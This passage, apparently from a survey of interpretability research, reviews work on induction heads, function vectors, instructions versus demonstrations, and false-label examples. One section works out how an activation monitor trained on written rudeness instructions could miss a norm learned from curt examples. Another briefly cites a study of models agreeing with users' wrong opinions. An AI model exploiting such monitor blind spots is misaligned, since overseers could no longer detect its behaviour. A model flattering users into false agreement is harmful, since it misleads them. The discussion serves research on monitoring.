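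They measured in-context learning by loss rather than few-shot accuracy. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and they compared it at the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. Across 34 transformers, the gap grew abruptly during a short stretch of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same stretch. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

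One-layer models developed no induction heads and little of the gap. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token, one-layer models developed the gap too, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only transformers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the gap.

They had no ablations for their large models and described the evidence from those models as correlational. They noted that the abrupt change might be the point at which a model learns to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

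### Extracting a function vector and putting it back

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. Their method has six steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct demonstrations of a task t, such as giving the opposite of a word. Average each head's output at the last token. Call this average āₜ for head a.
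2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "short". The model now gives the correct answer y less often.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt p̃, but replace the output of one head with āₜ. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

   function-vector score = P(y | p̃, with a replaced by āₜ) − P(y | p̃)

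4. Average this score over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task. The sum, vₜ = Σ āₜ, is the function vector.
6. Give the model a new word with no demonstrations, and add vₜ to its activations at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers: h′ = h + vₜ.

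On six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation, the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test included only words the model had got right with ten demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restored. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', the vector for opposites raised the rate of correct opposites from 1.5% to 55.2%.

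A function vector seems to work like a reference to a procedure that later layers carry out. The opposites task rules out a constant shift from one word's representation to another's. If adding v to "big" gave "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big", so 2v would be zero and the vector would have no effect. Later layers must therefore convert the word, which fits the finding that the vector has almost no effect when added near the end of the network. The vector also does more than make certain answer words more likely. Todd and colleagues built another vector that favoured the same top 100 words as the one for opposites, and it reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original.

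### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in the same models. They used Llama 2, seven Pythia models and four versions of GPT-2, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. All are small and old by current standards.

They computed the induction score of a head on a sequence of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 tokens again, r′₁ to r′₅₀:

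induction score = Σᵢ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to 50

Here A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the share of attention that the head gives, at the repeat of token i, to the token that followed i the first time. They averaged the score over 1,000 sequences and divided it by the total attention, so it lies between zero and one. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' score.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the other five had between 5% and 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so that overlap is one to three heads. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads.

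This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads, few-shot accuracy fell most when they chose heads by function-vector score. Removing heads by induction score also did more damage than removing random heads, and the two kinds of ablation became equally harmful as they removed more heads. The damage alone doesn't show that both mechanisms matter, because removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes any function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction.

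Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations with exclusion. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads this way did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did serious damage. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

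Most of the apparent effect of induction heads on few-shot accuracy came from heads that also scored high as function-vector heads. This counts against literal copying as an explanation of how the larger models did these tasks. Models may still fall back on copying when they fail to recognise the task, as Zhao and colleagues found.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, though, because they are chosen by their effect on the answer to few-shot prompts and then tested on few-shot accuracy, while induction heads are chosen by where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others, but many of the 19 came from the same collection.

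### What an ablation can miss

Removing a head can understate its importance if other heads compensate. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer that developed several induction heads. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy on its own, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others compensated. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, which leaves fewer to compensate. But the function-vector heads they protected from removal also had fairly high induction scores, so those heads might have done some of the copying in place of the removed ones.

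Removing a whole group of heads can also hide their effects, because opposing effects cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models. The task was to label pairs of digits by a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7". Some heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In one combination, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's advantage by 0.25 on a logarithmic scale, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it nearly unchanged. The model had only 54.6% accuracy on this two-way choice, so the balance may differ where models do well. The heads' roles also depended on the task. One group suppressed correct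 labels for digit pairs but supported correct answers for opposites.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used a more targeted intervention and attributed a larger role to induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to the tokens that an induction head would copy. Doing this to 1% of the induction heads lowered performance about as much as disabling those heads completely. This is good evidence that the attention pattern matters on their tasks, in which the model had to continue patterns in sequences of words or letters. It doesn't establish that the drop came from the loss of literal copying, because some of the blocked heads may also have been function-vector heads.

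### Why accuracy and token loss disagree

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations using the measure from 2022, which they call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million weights, the result was reversed. Removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models grew. They think earlier work reached a different conclusion mainly because it used a different measure.

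The two measures test different abilities. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, and by the 500th token the model has many to copy. In a few-shot prompt that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then ends with Peru, copying an earlier answer always gives the wrong city.

The measure also misses any increase in loss that is the same at both token positions. Suppose removing one set of heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token. The difference between the two losses doesn't change, so the measure shows no effect. If removing another set raises the loss by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.25 at the 500th, the measure changes by 0.2, even though removing the first set raised the loss more at both positions.

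Recent results resemble this made-up example. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in three further models and finds the same split between the two measures. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm early in a text than removing induction heads, but this harm then mostly levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. A measure based on the difference between an early and a late token will therefore show a larger effect for induction heads.

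Those experiments also suggest that architecture affects how much a model relies on each type of head. One model was grown deeper during training, and another ran layers in a loop. When the ablations were large, both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, even for few-shot accuracy. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three models.

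### From induction head to function-vector head

The correlation between induction and function-vector scores may come from how heads change during training. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

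Yin and Steinhardt suggest that a head may first learn induction, copying what followed a matching token, and that training later turns it into something more useful. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout. Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether the heads continue to do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because their attention has become more varied. That is hard to reconcile with the ablations, since function-vector heads without high induction scores matter a great deal by themselves.

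Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so copying, or something that develops alongside it, may have contributed to the early rise. Researchers could test whether function-vector heads need induction heads as precursors by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form. Singh and colleagues have already used this kind of intervention on small transformers, fixing some activations while the rest of the network learns.

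### Induction heads and label recognition

The exclusion result seems to conflict with Yang, Cho and Inoue's findings that induction heads mainly help a model recognise which labels are possible, and that removing them is very damaging. The conflict arises partly because the tasks differ. Yang, Cho and Inoue used classification, where the correct answer is normally one of a few labels already in the prompt, so copying any of them at least narrows the choice. But many of the tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison require a word that has not yet appeared in the prompt.

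The studies also identify induction heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt used attention on repeated random tokens, and Yang, Cho and Inoue used attention to the demonstrated labels. But Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads also attend mainly to the demonstrated answers, and that some of them don't behave like induction heads on other repeated text. Those heads would count as induction heads under Yang, Cho and Inoue's criterion but not under Yin and Steinhardt's. Yang, Cho and Inoue also did not exclude function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, so some of the damage could have come from ablating heads that were both.

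The two results are therefore largely compatible. Yang, Cho and Inoue present theirs as agreeing with Yin and Steinhardt, whom they credit with finding a strong overlap between the two kinds of head. That description fits the correlated scores but not the top-ranked heads, which hardly overlapped. It is unclear whether heads that copy literally and have low function-vector scores help a model keep to the permitted labels. One could test this by removing only those heads on a classification task and counting how many answers are still permitted labels.

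### Induction over roles instead of words

Some heads seem to perform a kind of induction that the random-token test doesn't detect. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied abstract rules in Llama3-70B. A prompt might contain the triples "pen moon pen" and "lake fork lake", followed by "sun desk". The rule is ABA, where the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "sun". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "desk". The words are random and new in each triple, so copying an answer from an earlier triple doesn't work. The model got 95% right with two examples.

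They found three groups of heads that handle the problem in stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each triple and mark the third word with its role, A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third position of the earlier triples and predict which role comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with the predicted role in the current triple. Removing the top heads of any group quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero, while removing other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all were gone.

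Heads' scores for symbolic induction correlated strongly with their function-vector scores (0.82) but only weakly with their ordinary induction scores (0.13). This suggests that, at least on this task, function-vector heads continue a sequence of roles much as ordinary induction heads continue a sequence of words. The results support Olsson and colleagues' expectation that induction would extend to abstract patterns. However, they had also suggested that the heads that copy literal text would handle these patterns, and here mostly different heads did so.

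In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) tested the link with function vectors by intervening in Gemma 2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. She extracted a vector for each rule from prompts with ten examples, then added it while the model processed only the first two words of a triple. Without examples, neither rule is correct, so the baseline figures below show only how often the model happened to follow each one.

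| Intervention, with no examples in the prompt | Answers that follow ABA | Answers that follow ABB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The vector fully replaced the output of the symbolic induction heads for ABB and partly replaced it for ABA. It could not replace the retrieval heads. The vector supplies the rule, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn "the word in role A" into "sun". This fits the earlier evidence that a function vector triggers a procedure instead of specifying an answer. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, but the size of the added vector doesn't explain the result, because a random vector of the same length left accuracy at 0.5%.

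The same circuit was already present when the model performed badly. Accuracy on ABA was 17% with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten. Largely the same heads were responsible throughout, and their contributions grew as much as eightfold. When Wessel copied the activations of symbolic induction and retrieval heads from a ten-example prompt into one with no examples, 56% of answers followed ABA, and the same two words produced a different answer if the activations came from an ABB prompt. On the latent-concept account, the examples seem to increase the weight of a rule that the model can already apply. However, this evidence covers only simple rules, and the main task ends in a copying step.

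### Why the method would miss a norm

These experiments favour task inference over literal copying on the tasks tested. They show that a model can represent a task in a form that later layers use and that transfers to new prompts. They provide much less evidence about norms. Todd and colleagues used more than 40 tasks, most with a single word as input and answer, such as opposites and capitals. A few involved short texts, and the vector had little effect in GPT-J on one of these, judging the sentiment of film reviews. All the accuracy scores measured whether the model produced the right word, counting only the first token if the word had several.

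A vector extracted from single English words and their French translations sometimes made GPT-J continue a whole English sentence in French, so it affected more than the word-to-word mapping in the demonstrations. But writing in French is still a task, and the result doesn't indicate that the model had inferred anything about a speaker.

The extraction method is also likely to miss heads that carry norms, because it finds heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt. In the travel prompt from the beginning, shuffling might leave "Is Lisbon warm in March?" with the answer "Two hours." The answers no longer match the questions, but they are as curt as before. If a head encodes the speaker's brusqueness, it will do so in the shuffled prompt too. Replacing its output with the average from correct prompts will then change very little, so the head will score near zero.

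To look for a norm, researchers would need to corrupt the prompt differently, for example with the short but friendly answers suggested earlier, and score the manner of the whole reply, since no single next word is correct. They could then add the resulting vector while the model answers the bereaved person, with no travel examples in the prompt. If the reply became colder without becoming shorter, that would be evidence that the model represents a manner separately from the task that demonstrated it. Finding a trace of curtness in the activations would be weaker evidence, since the model might not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against inferring too much from the presence of information in a network. Work on character directions usually starts from average activations instead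 of the effects of individual heads, so researchers would need a separate ablation to show that norms and tasks depend on the same heads.

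## The same task shown by examples and stated in words

To get a model to name the capital of Egypt, a user can show it a few countries with their capitals or write "Map country names to their capitals". The function vectors described so far came from prompts with examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to written instructions to test whether a model represents the task the same way in both cases.

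### Extracting a vector from an instruction

The original method shuffles the answers in a prompt. Instructions contain no answers, so Davidson and colleagues replaced them with uninformative text of similar length and probability. This text was a nonsense string of tokens, a snippet of Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. For "Create an opposing term", the replacements included "The adult cattle egret" and "Provide the plural version".

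A large model, Llama-3.1-405B, was given examples of each task and wrote instructions for a smaller model. The researchers kept the five instructions that worked best for each task. They then scored the attention heads using Todd and colleagues' method, but with the uninformative text in place of the shuffled prompt. They averaged the scores over tasks, over short and long instructions, and over the three kinds of replacement. To get the instruction vector for a task, they took the 20 highest-scoring heads, averaged each head's output over prompts with a working instruction, and summed the averages.

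They ran this on 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Llama and OLMo families, before and after post-training, and looked most closely at four Llama 3 models. The 50 tasks, such as opposites, translation and picking the animal out of a list of objects, came mostly from Todd and colleagues. They left out sentiment and a few other classification tasks because a short instruction often doesn't specify which labels the answer may use. The comparison therefore omits the kind of task on which the set of labels mattered so much in the scrambled-label experiments.

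### What each vector does

Adding the instruction vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 8% on bare queries and 85% with the five best instructions in the prompt. The vector therefore reproduces much of the instruction's effect, but not all of it.

Demonstration vectors did better in their own test than instruction vectors did in theirs. But the demonstration test included ten examples with shuffled answers, which still show the model what an answer looks like, while the instruction test used only a bare query. When the researchers swapped the tests, both kinds of vector did worse, especially the instruction vectors.

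Adding both vectors together worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the standard layer for adding the vectors was a poor choice. The gain from combining the vectors is only weak evidence that they carry different information, because adding two vectors also changes the activations more than adding one. When Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice as a control, it worked about as well as adding the pair in some models and tests.

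Post-training affected the two vectors differently. The effect of each training stage can be seen in OLMo 2 because its developers released a version from each one. Demonstration vectors worked well in all four versions. Instruction vectors were weaker in the base model and improved twice. The first improvement came after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample responses, and the second after preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

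Steering a base model with an instruction vector from its post-trained version raised accuracy almost to the post-trained level in three base models, but failed in the Llama 3.2 models. It seems that at least some base models can already do the task once they have the right vector, and that post-training makes them better at producing that vector from written instructions.

### Which heads the two forms share

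The two forms shared 7 of their top 20 heads in the two models with 3 billion weights, and 4 in the two with 8 billion. Most of the heads differ, but the overlap is far above chance. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share 20 × 20 / 1,024, or about 0.4, on average.

The cut-off at 20 heads also suits demonstrations better than instructions. In the four main models, the top demonstration heads had average scores two to five times those of the top instruction heads. An instruction's effect is spread over more heads, so the top 20 capture less of it.

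Davidson and colleagues next built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one form of the task and taking their average outputs from the other. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually by less when they chose heads with instructions and took outputs from demonstrations than when they did the reverse. Two controls suggest that the choice of heads matters. Vectors built from heads with scores near zero had no effect, and vectors built from the heads with the most negative scores often lowered accuracy.

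They concluded that instructions draw on heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. They also support this with the heads' scores, given here as the rise in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Demonstration heads, tested on demonstrations | Instruction heads, tested on demonstrations | Demonstration heads, tested on instructions | Instruction heads, tested on instructions |
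| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The scores support the claim that the two sets of heads have different functions, but they are poor evidence for the asymmetry. Instruction heads score higher on demonstrations than demonstration heads do on instructions, but the top heads generally score higher on demonstrations. Adjusting for this reverses the order. Instruction heads reach only 16 to 25% of the demonstration heads' score on demonstrations, while demonstration heads reach 28 to 50% of the instruction heads' score on instructions.

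### Separate routes and a shared one

Disabling one form and testing the other gives better evidence that the two are separable. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, gave every attention head in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct an adjustable gate that could weaken its output. They fitted the gates on five tasks to ruin performance on one form while preserving it on the other, then tested them on a sixth task not used in the fitting.

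The form that Nam and colleagues had targeted collapsed on the sixth task too. With gates set to disrupt instructions, accuracy at forming plurals fell from 98% to 0% when the task came as an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it came as examples. With gates set to disrupt examples, accuracy fell to 0% on examples, but it also fell to 21% on instructions. Performance on the form they meant to preserve held up in four of six tasks for examples and in three of six for instructions. This shows that one route can fail without the other, but not that a model normally uses only one of them, since they also found that models contain several sets of heads that can each do the same task.

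Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, later found heads that the two forms share. They translated each head's output directly into the words it makes more likely. Some heads produced words that describe the task, such as "cities" for naming a capital and "opposite" for giving an antonym. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were common to both forms of a task. Most of them were not among the top function-vector heads, so a study of function vectors would have missed them.

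To test whether the shared heads do the same job, Yang, Li and colleagues copied the heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only a query. Outputs recorded from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task did not. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance across 17 tasks. The criterion for selecting these heads was also fairly loose, since a head qualified if a single task word appeared among its top ten words in a tenth of the prompts. Still, we can no longer safely say that models have no common representation of a task, a claim Davidson and colleagues were careful not to make.

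Even two sets of examples can produce different function vectors for the same concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that these vectors are nearly orthogonal (at right angles) when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. It also identifies a second kind of vector that is more stable across formats. This second kind is built from attention heads chosen for that stability, which are not the heads that drive performance.

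### A norm in an instruction and a norm in examples

An assistant usually gets a norm as an instruction, such as "be brief and businesslike with customers". It can also infer a norm from examples, like the three curt answers about travel. If the network represents these two forms of a norm as differently as it represents the two forms of a task, a monitor built on one form could miss the other.

Suppose a monitor measures how far the activations h point along a vector v that researchers extracted from written instructions to be rude:

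monitor reading = h · v / ‖v‖

If curt examples instead add a vector w, the reading rises by ‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. At 60 degrees the monitor registers half of w, and at 90 degrees it registers none, however rude the reply is. Davidson and colleagues raise a similar concern about tasks presented in disguised or adversarial forms, or through role prompts. The more stable vectors might avoid this problem, but they could also register a concept that doesn't influence the answer.

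None of this has been shown for norms. The tasks were simple mappings, mostly from a word or a short list to a single word, and no experiment tested how a speaker should behave. The function-vector comparison also covered only models with up to 8 billion weights. Two routes that begin in different heads may join later, because Davidson and colleagues found that the average outputs of the heads shared by both forms became more alike in later layers. A monitor that reads those layers, or the finished reply, might detect both forms.

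The extraction method for instructions would at least be easier to adapt to norms than the one for demonstrations. Shuffled answers stay curt, but a researcher can replace "be brusque with everyone" with "be warm with everyone", much as Davidson and colleagues substituted instructions for other tasks. The next step would be to disable the heads that carry the written norm, put the curt travel examples in the prompt, and ask the question about grief. If the examples still made the reply colder, the demonstrated norm would have a route of its own. (Some experiments on group norms also mention in words that a norm may exist, which mixes the two forms.)

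### Putting the examples into words

A monitor that handles only instructions could still cover examples if the model first described in words what the examples imply. Liu, Neubig and Andreas tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two Llama 2 models can do this. In one test, the model received five pairs of numbers generated by a function such as y = 20x − 13 and had to give the output for a new input.

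GPT-4-turbo got 30% right from the examples alone and 96% when the prompt stated the function, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. When asked for the function, it proposed slopes that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, so it could often state a rule that it failed to apply when answering directly. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the correlation between stating the right function and answering correctly from examples was effectively zero (0.0013). Liu, Neubig and Andreas found similarly weak links in an invented language of colour words.

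Stating a correct rule did not always help either. In the colour language, GPT-4-turbo did better with its own partly wrong rules than with the true ones. In translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, most models made little use of a word list and grammar notes.

Later models are better at stating rules. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, found that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3 at stating simple rules for classifying text. GPT-3 could not state seven of the ten rules in their test even after extra training on correct explanations. But inferring a rule from examples remained harder than following a stated one. *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests models on altered arithmetic, reports that most models given only the rule could beat a model given 512 examples without it.

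The gap between using a rule and stating it has also persisted in more recent models. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B on text adventures. In one, the player reads accounts of earlier quests and has to infer which weapon defeats a guardian of a given class and role. The accounts always contained enough information to identify the rule. Human players beat the best model by 13% on a measure of acting on the rule efficiently and by 30% on stating it. Only seven people took part. Some of the models were small versions, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest current models.

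In the 2026 study by Liu, Wan and Liu, asking a model to reason before stating the rule did not reliably help, but training did. A model trained to state rules that require a minimum number of conditions, and to make predictions from them, also got better at stating rules that require all of their conditions or any one of them. Training therefore seems able to reduce the weakness originally found, at least for rules with a known form. A norm such as "be brusque" has no fixed list of attributes to recover, so it would need its own test.

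## Wrong answers as examples

Suppose a prompt contains the sums 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and then asks for 3+3. False examples are a hard case because they can mean several things. The user may be defining a new task, such as adding one to every sum, or the speaker may be unreliable. The answers may also be nothing more than text to repeat. These possibilities predict different answers to the next sum and to a question on another subject:

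| What the model takes from the examples | Answer to 3+3 | Capital of France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A task: add, then add one | 7 | Paris |
| A norm: answers here are unreliable | Some wrong number | Wrong more often than usual |
| A pattern to copy | 3 or 5 | Paris, or a stray number |

Random labels give a model no rule to learn, so experimenters often use labels that are wrong in a consistent way. In a news dataset, every world story might carry the label "Sports" and every sports story the label "Business". If there are only two labels, a speaker who always lies gives the same answers as one who has swapped the labels. With four, a liar can choose from three wrong answers for each story, but a relabelling rule allows only one.

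### Reading a prediction from the middle of a network

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested consistent false labels on 11 models that are now old, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters. They used 14 text classification datasets and up to 40 examples per prompt. GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 false examples than with 40 true ones. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were true and half were false.

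GPT-J's errors followed the false rule. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, it chose the label the rule required about twice as often after 40 false examples as with none. An unreliable speaker's errors should scatter over all the wrong labels, so this favours relabelling or copying as the explanation.

To find out where in the network the errors arise, the researchers used a method called the logit lens, which computes the scores for the next token from an earlier layer ℓ instead of the last one:

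scores after layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector of activations at the last position after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and W is the unembedding matrix. The result approximates the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. The two diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28 for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with true examples and declined with false ones. The researchers call this decline overthinking and also found it in three models trained to follow instructions. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better accuracy with false examples than running the whole model.

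Besides attention heads, each layer contains a component called an MLP, which processes each position on its own. Removing either kind of component from the late layers shows which one is responsible. The figures are average accuracies over the 14 datasets, corrected for any general preference for one label:

| Model and what the researchers removed | False examples | True examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
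| GPT-J, nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-J, late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| GPT-J, late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, nothing | 45.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, late attention heads | 44.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-NeoX, late MLPs | 44.8% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, the late heads account for nearly all of the late decline, but with them removed, accuracy with false examples was still 17 points below accuracy with true ones. The late heads therefore explain only part of the loss in accuracy from false examples. In GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the study, removing them did not help.

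### Late heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that find earlier examples of the same class as the new input and copy their labels. They scored each head by where it attends from the new input x:

prefix-matching score = Σ_same A(x → yᵢ) − Σ_other A(x → yᵢ) / (L − 1)

A(x → yᵢ) is the share of attention that goes to the label of example i. The first sum covers examples of the same class as x, the second covers all other examples, and L is the number of labels. In their toy dataset, the task is to classify an object as a plant, a sport or an animal. Suppose the false examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the new object is a beet. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the labels of those three examples and 20% to the labels of the other examples scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5.

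The researchers set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring attention heads, about 1% of its heads, to zero. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, averaged over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy on true examples by about one point. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers had chosen the five heads using only the toy dataset, so the same heads seem to have this effect across many tasks. The researchers call them false induction heads. These heads also raised the score of the false label well above that of the correct one.

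A head that copies the label of same-class examples also relabels the class, because it gives every member the same new label. To do this, it has to use information about the class, much like the reader heads that Gao and Gao found for nonsense labels. When the label list is short and every label appears in the prompt, finding such heads does not show whether the model was merely copying or performing a relabelling task.

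Halawi and colleagues argue against pure relabelling on other grounds. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a set of film reviews, predictions from the middle layers were no better than chance. If the model had just learned an arbitrary mapping, the meaning of the labels should not have mattered. But a model that first judges the review and then relabels its judgement would produce the same contrast. The logit lens could detect that judgement only with the original labels, because only they name it.

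Later work on a smaller model shows a sharper override. *In-Context Fixation* reports that after eight examples with the same wrong label, the right answer could be read from layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B almost 100% of the time, but 0% of the time by layer 14. The latent-concept account describes how the final answer depends on the prompt and does not specify the intermediate steps, so the paper goes too far in arguing that no Bayesian calculation would compute the right answer and then discard it. Better evidence for copying is the paper's finding that one correct example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first. If a model weighed the examples as evidence about a task, their order should matter much less.

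The late override may not carry over to larger models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for it in three models responding to users who stated wrong opinions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between runs with right and wrong opinions grew steadily up to the last layer, with no separate reversal. This is only indirect evidence about false examples, because a user's opinion is not a demonstration.

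### From 1+1=3 to 3+3=7

An experiment can rule out copying more directly if the required answer never appears in the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) did this in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* with off-by-one addition, using numbers up to 999 and up to 32 examples. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion weights, improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight.

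They traced the mechanism in Gemma-2 9B with a method called path patching. They ran the model on true sums and on off-by-one sums. Then they put a head's output from the true run into the off-by-one run, letting the change reach only a chosen later part of the network. If the model's preference shifted from 7 back towards 6, that head had helped to produce the extra one. Working backwards from the answer, they found three groups of heads, which they interpret as follows:

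1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the early layers already favour 2 as the next token, but the next token turns out to be 3. From the position of the 3, eight *previous-token heads* attend back to the equals sign and register the discrepancy.
2. At the equals sign in "3+3=", the early layers favour 6. Six *function-induction heads* attend to the answers in the earlier examples, retrieve the discrepancy and write "+1" into the activations.
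3. Four *consolidation heads* in the last two layers combine the information into a final answer. Their role is the least clear, because their overall effect is to push the answer back towards 6.

The first two steps have the same structure as ordinary induction, except that the later heads retrieve an operation to apply to a new number instead of a token to copy.

With 16 examples, Gemma-2 gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with those from true sums, the figure fell to 0%, and the model answered 100% of the sums correctly. Replacing six random heads changed little. The model was therefore still doing ordinary addition when it gave the wrong answers, followed by a separable second step.

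### Several heads, each with part of the "+1"

To see what each head contributes, Ye and colleagues separately added the outputs of the six heads, and of three others with weaker effects, to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the expected answer is 3. One head raised the score of the next number, 4. Another lowered the score of 3, another lowered 2, and another raised all the digits above 3. Combined, the nine outputs favoured 4, and the same held for other starting digits. When the examples were off by two, or off in the negative direction, the outputs of several heads changed to match. So these heads carry an offset that the model infers from the prompt.

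The same heads also contribute to other tasks that alter a familiar answer:

- adding two to every sum
- answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one, so that A becomes B
- the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet
- addition in base 8

In each case, replacing the outputs of the six heads lowered accuracy on the altered task and made the ordinary answer more common. Accuracy was still 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% on the cipher, but replacing the outputs of all nine heads reduced it to about zero on both.

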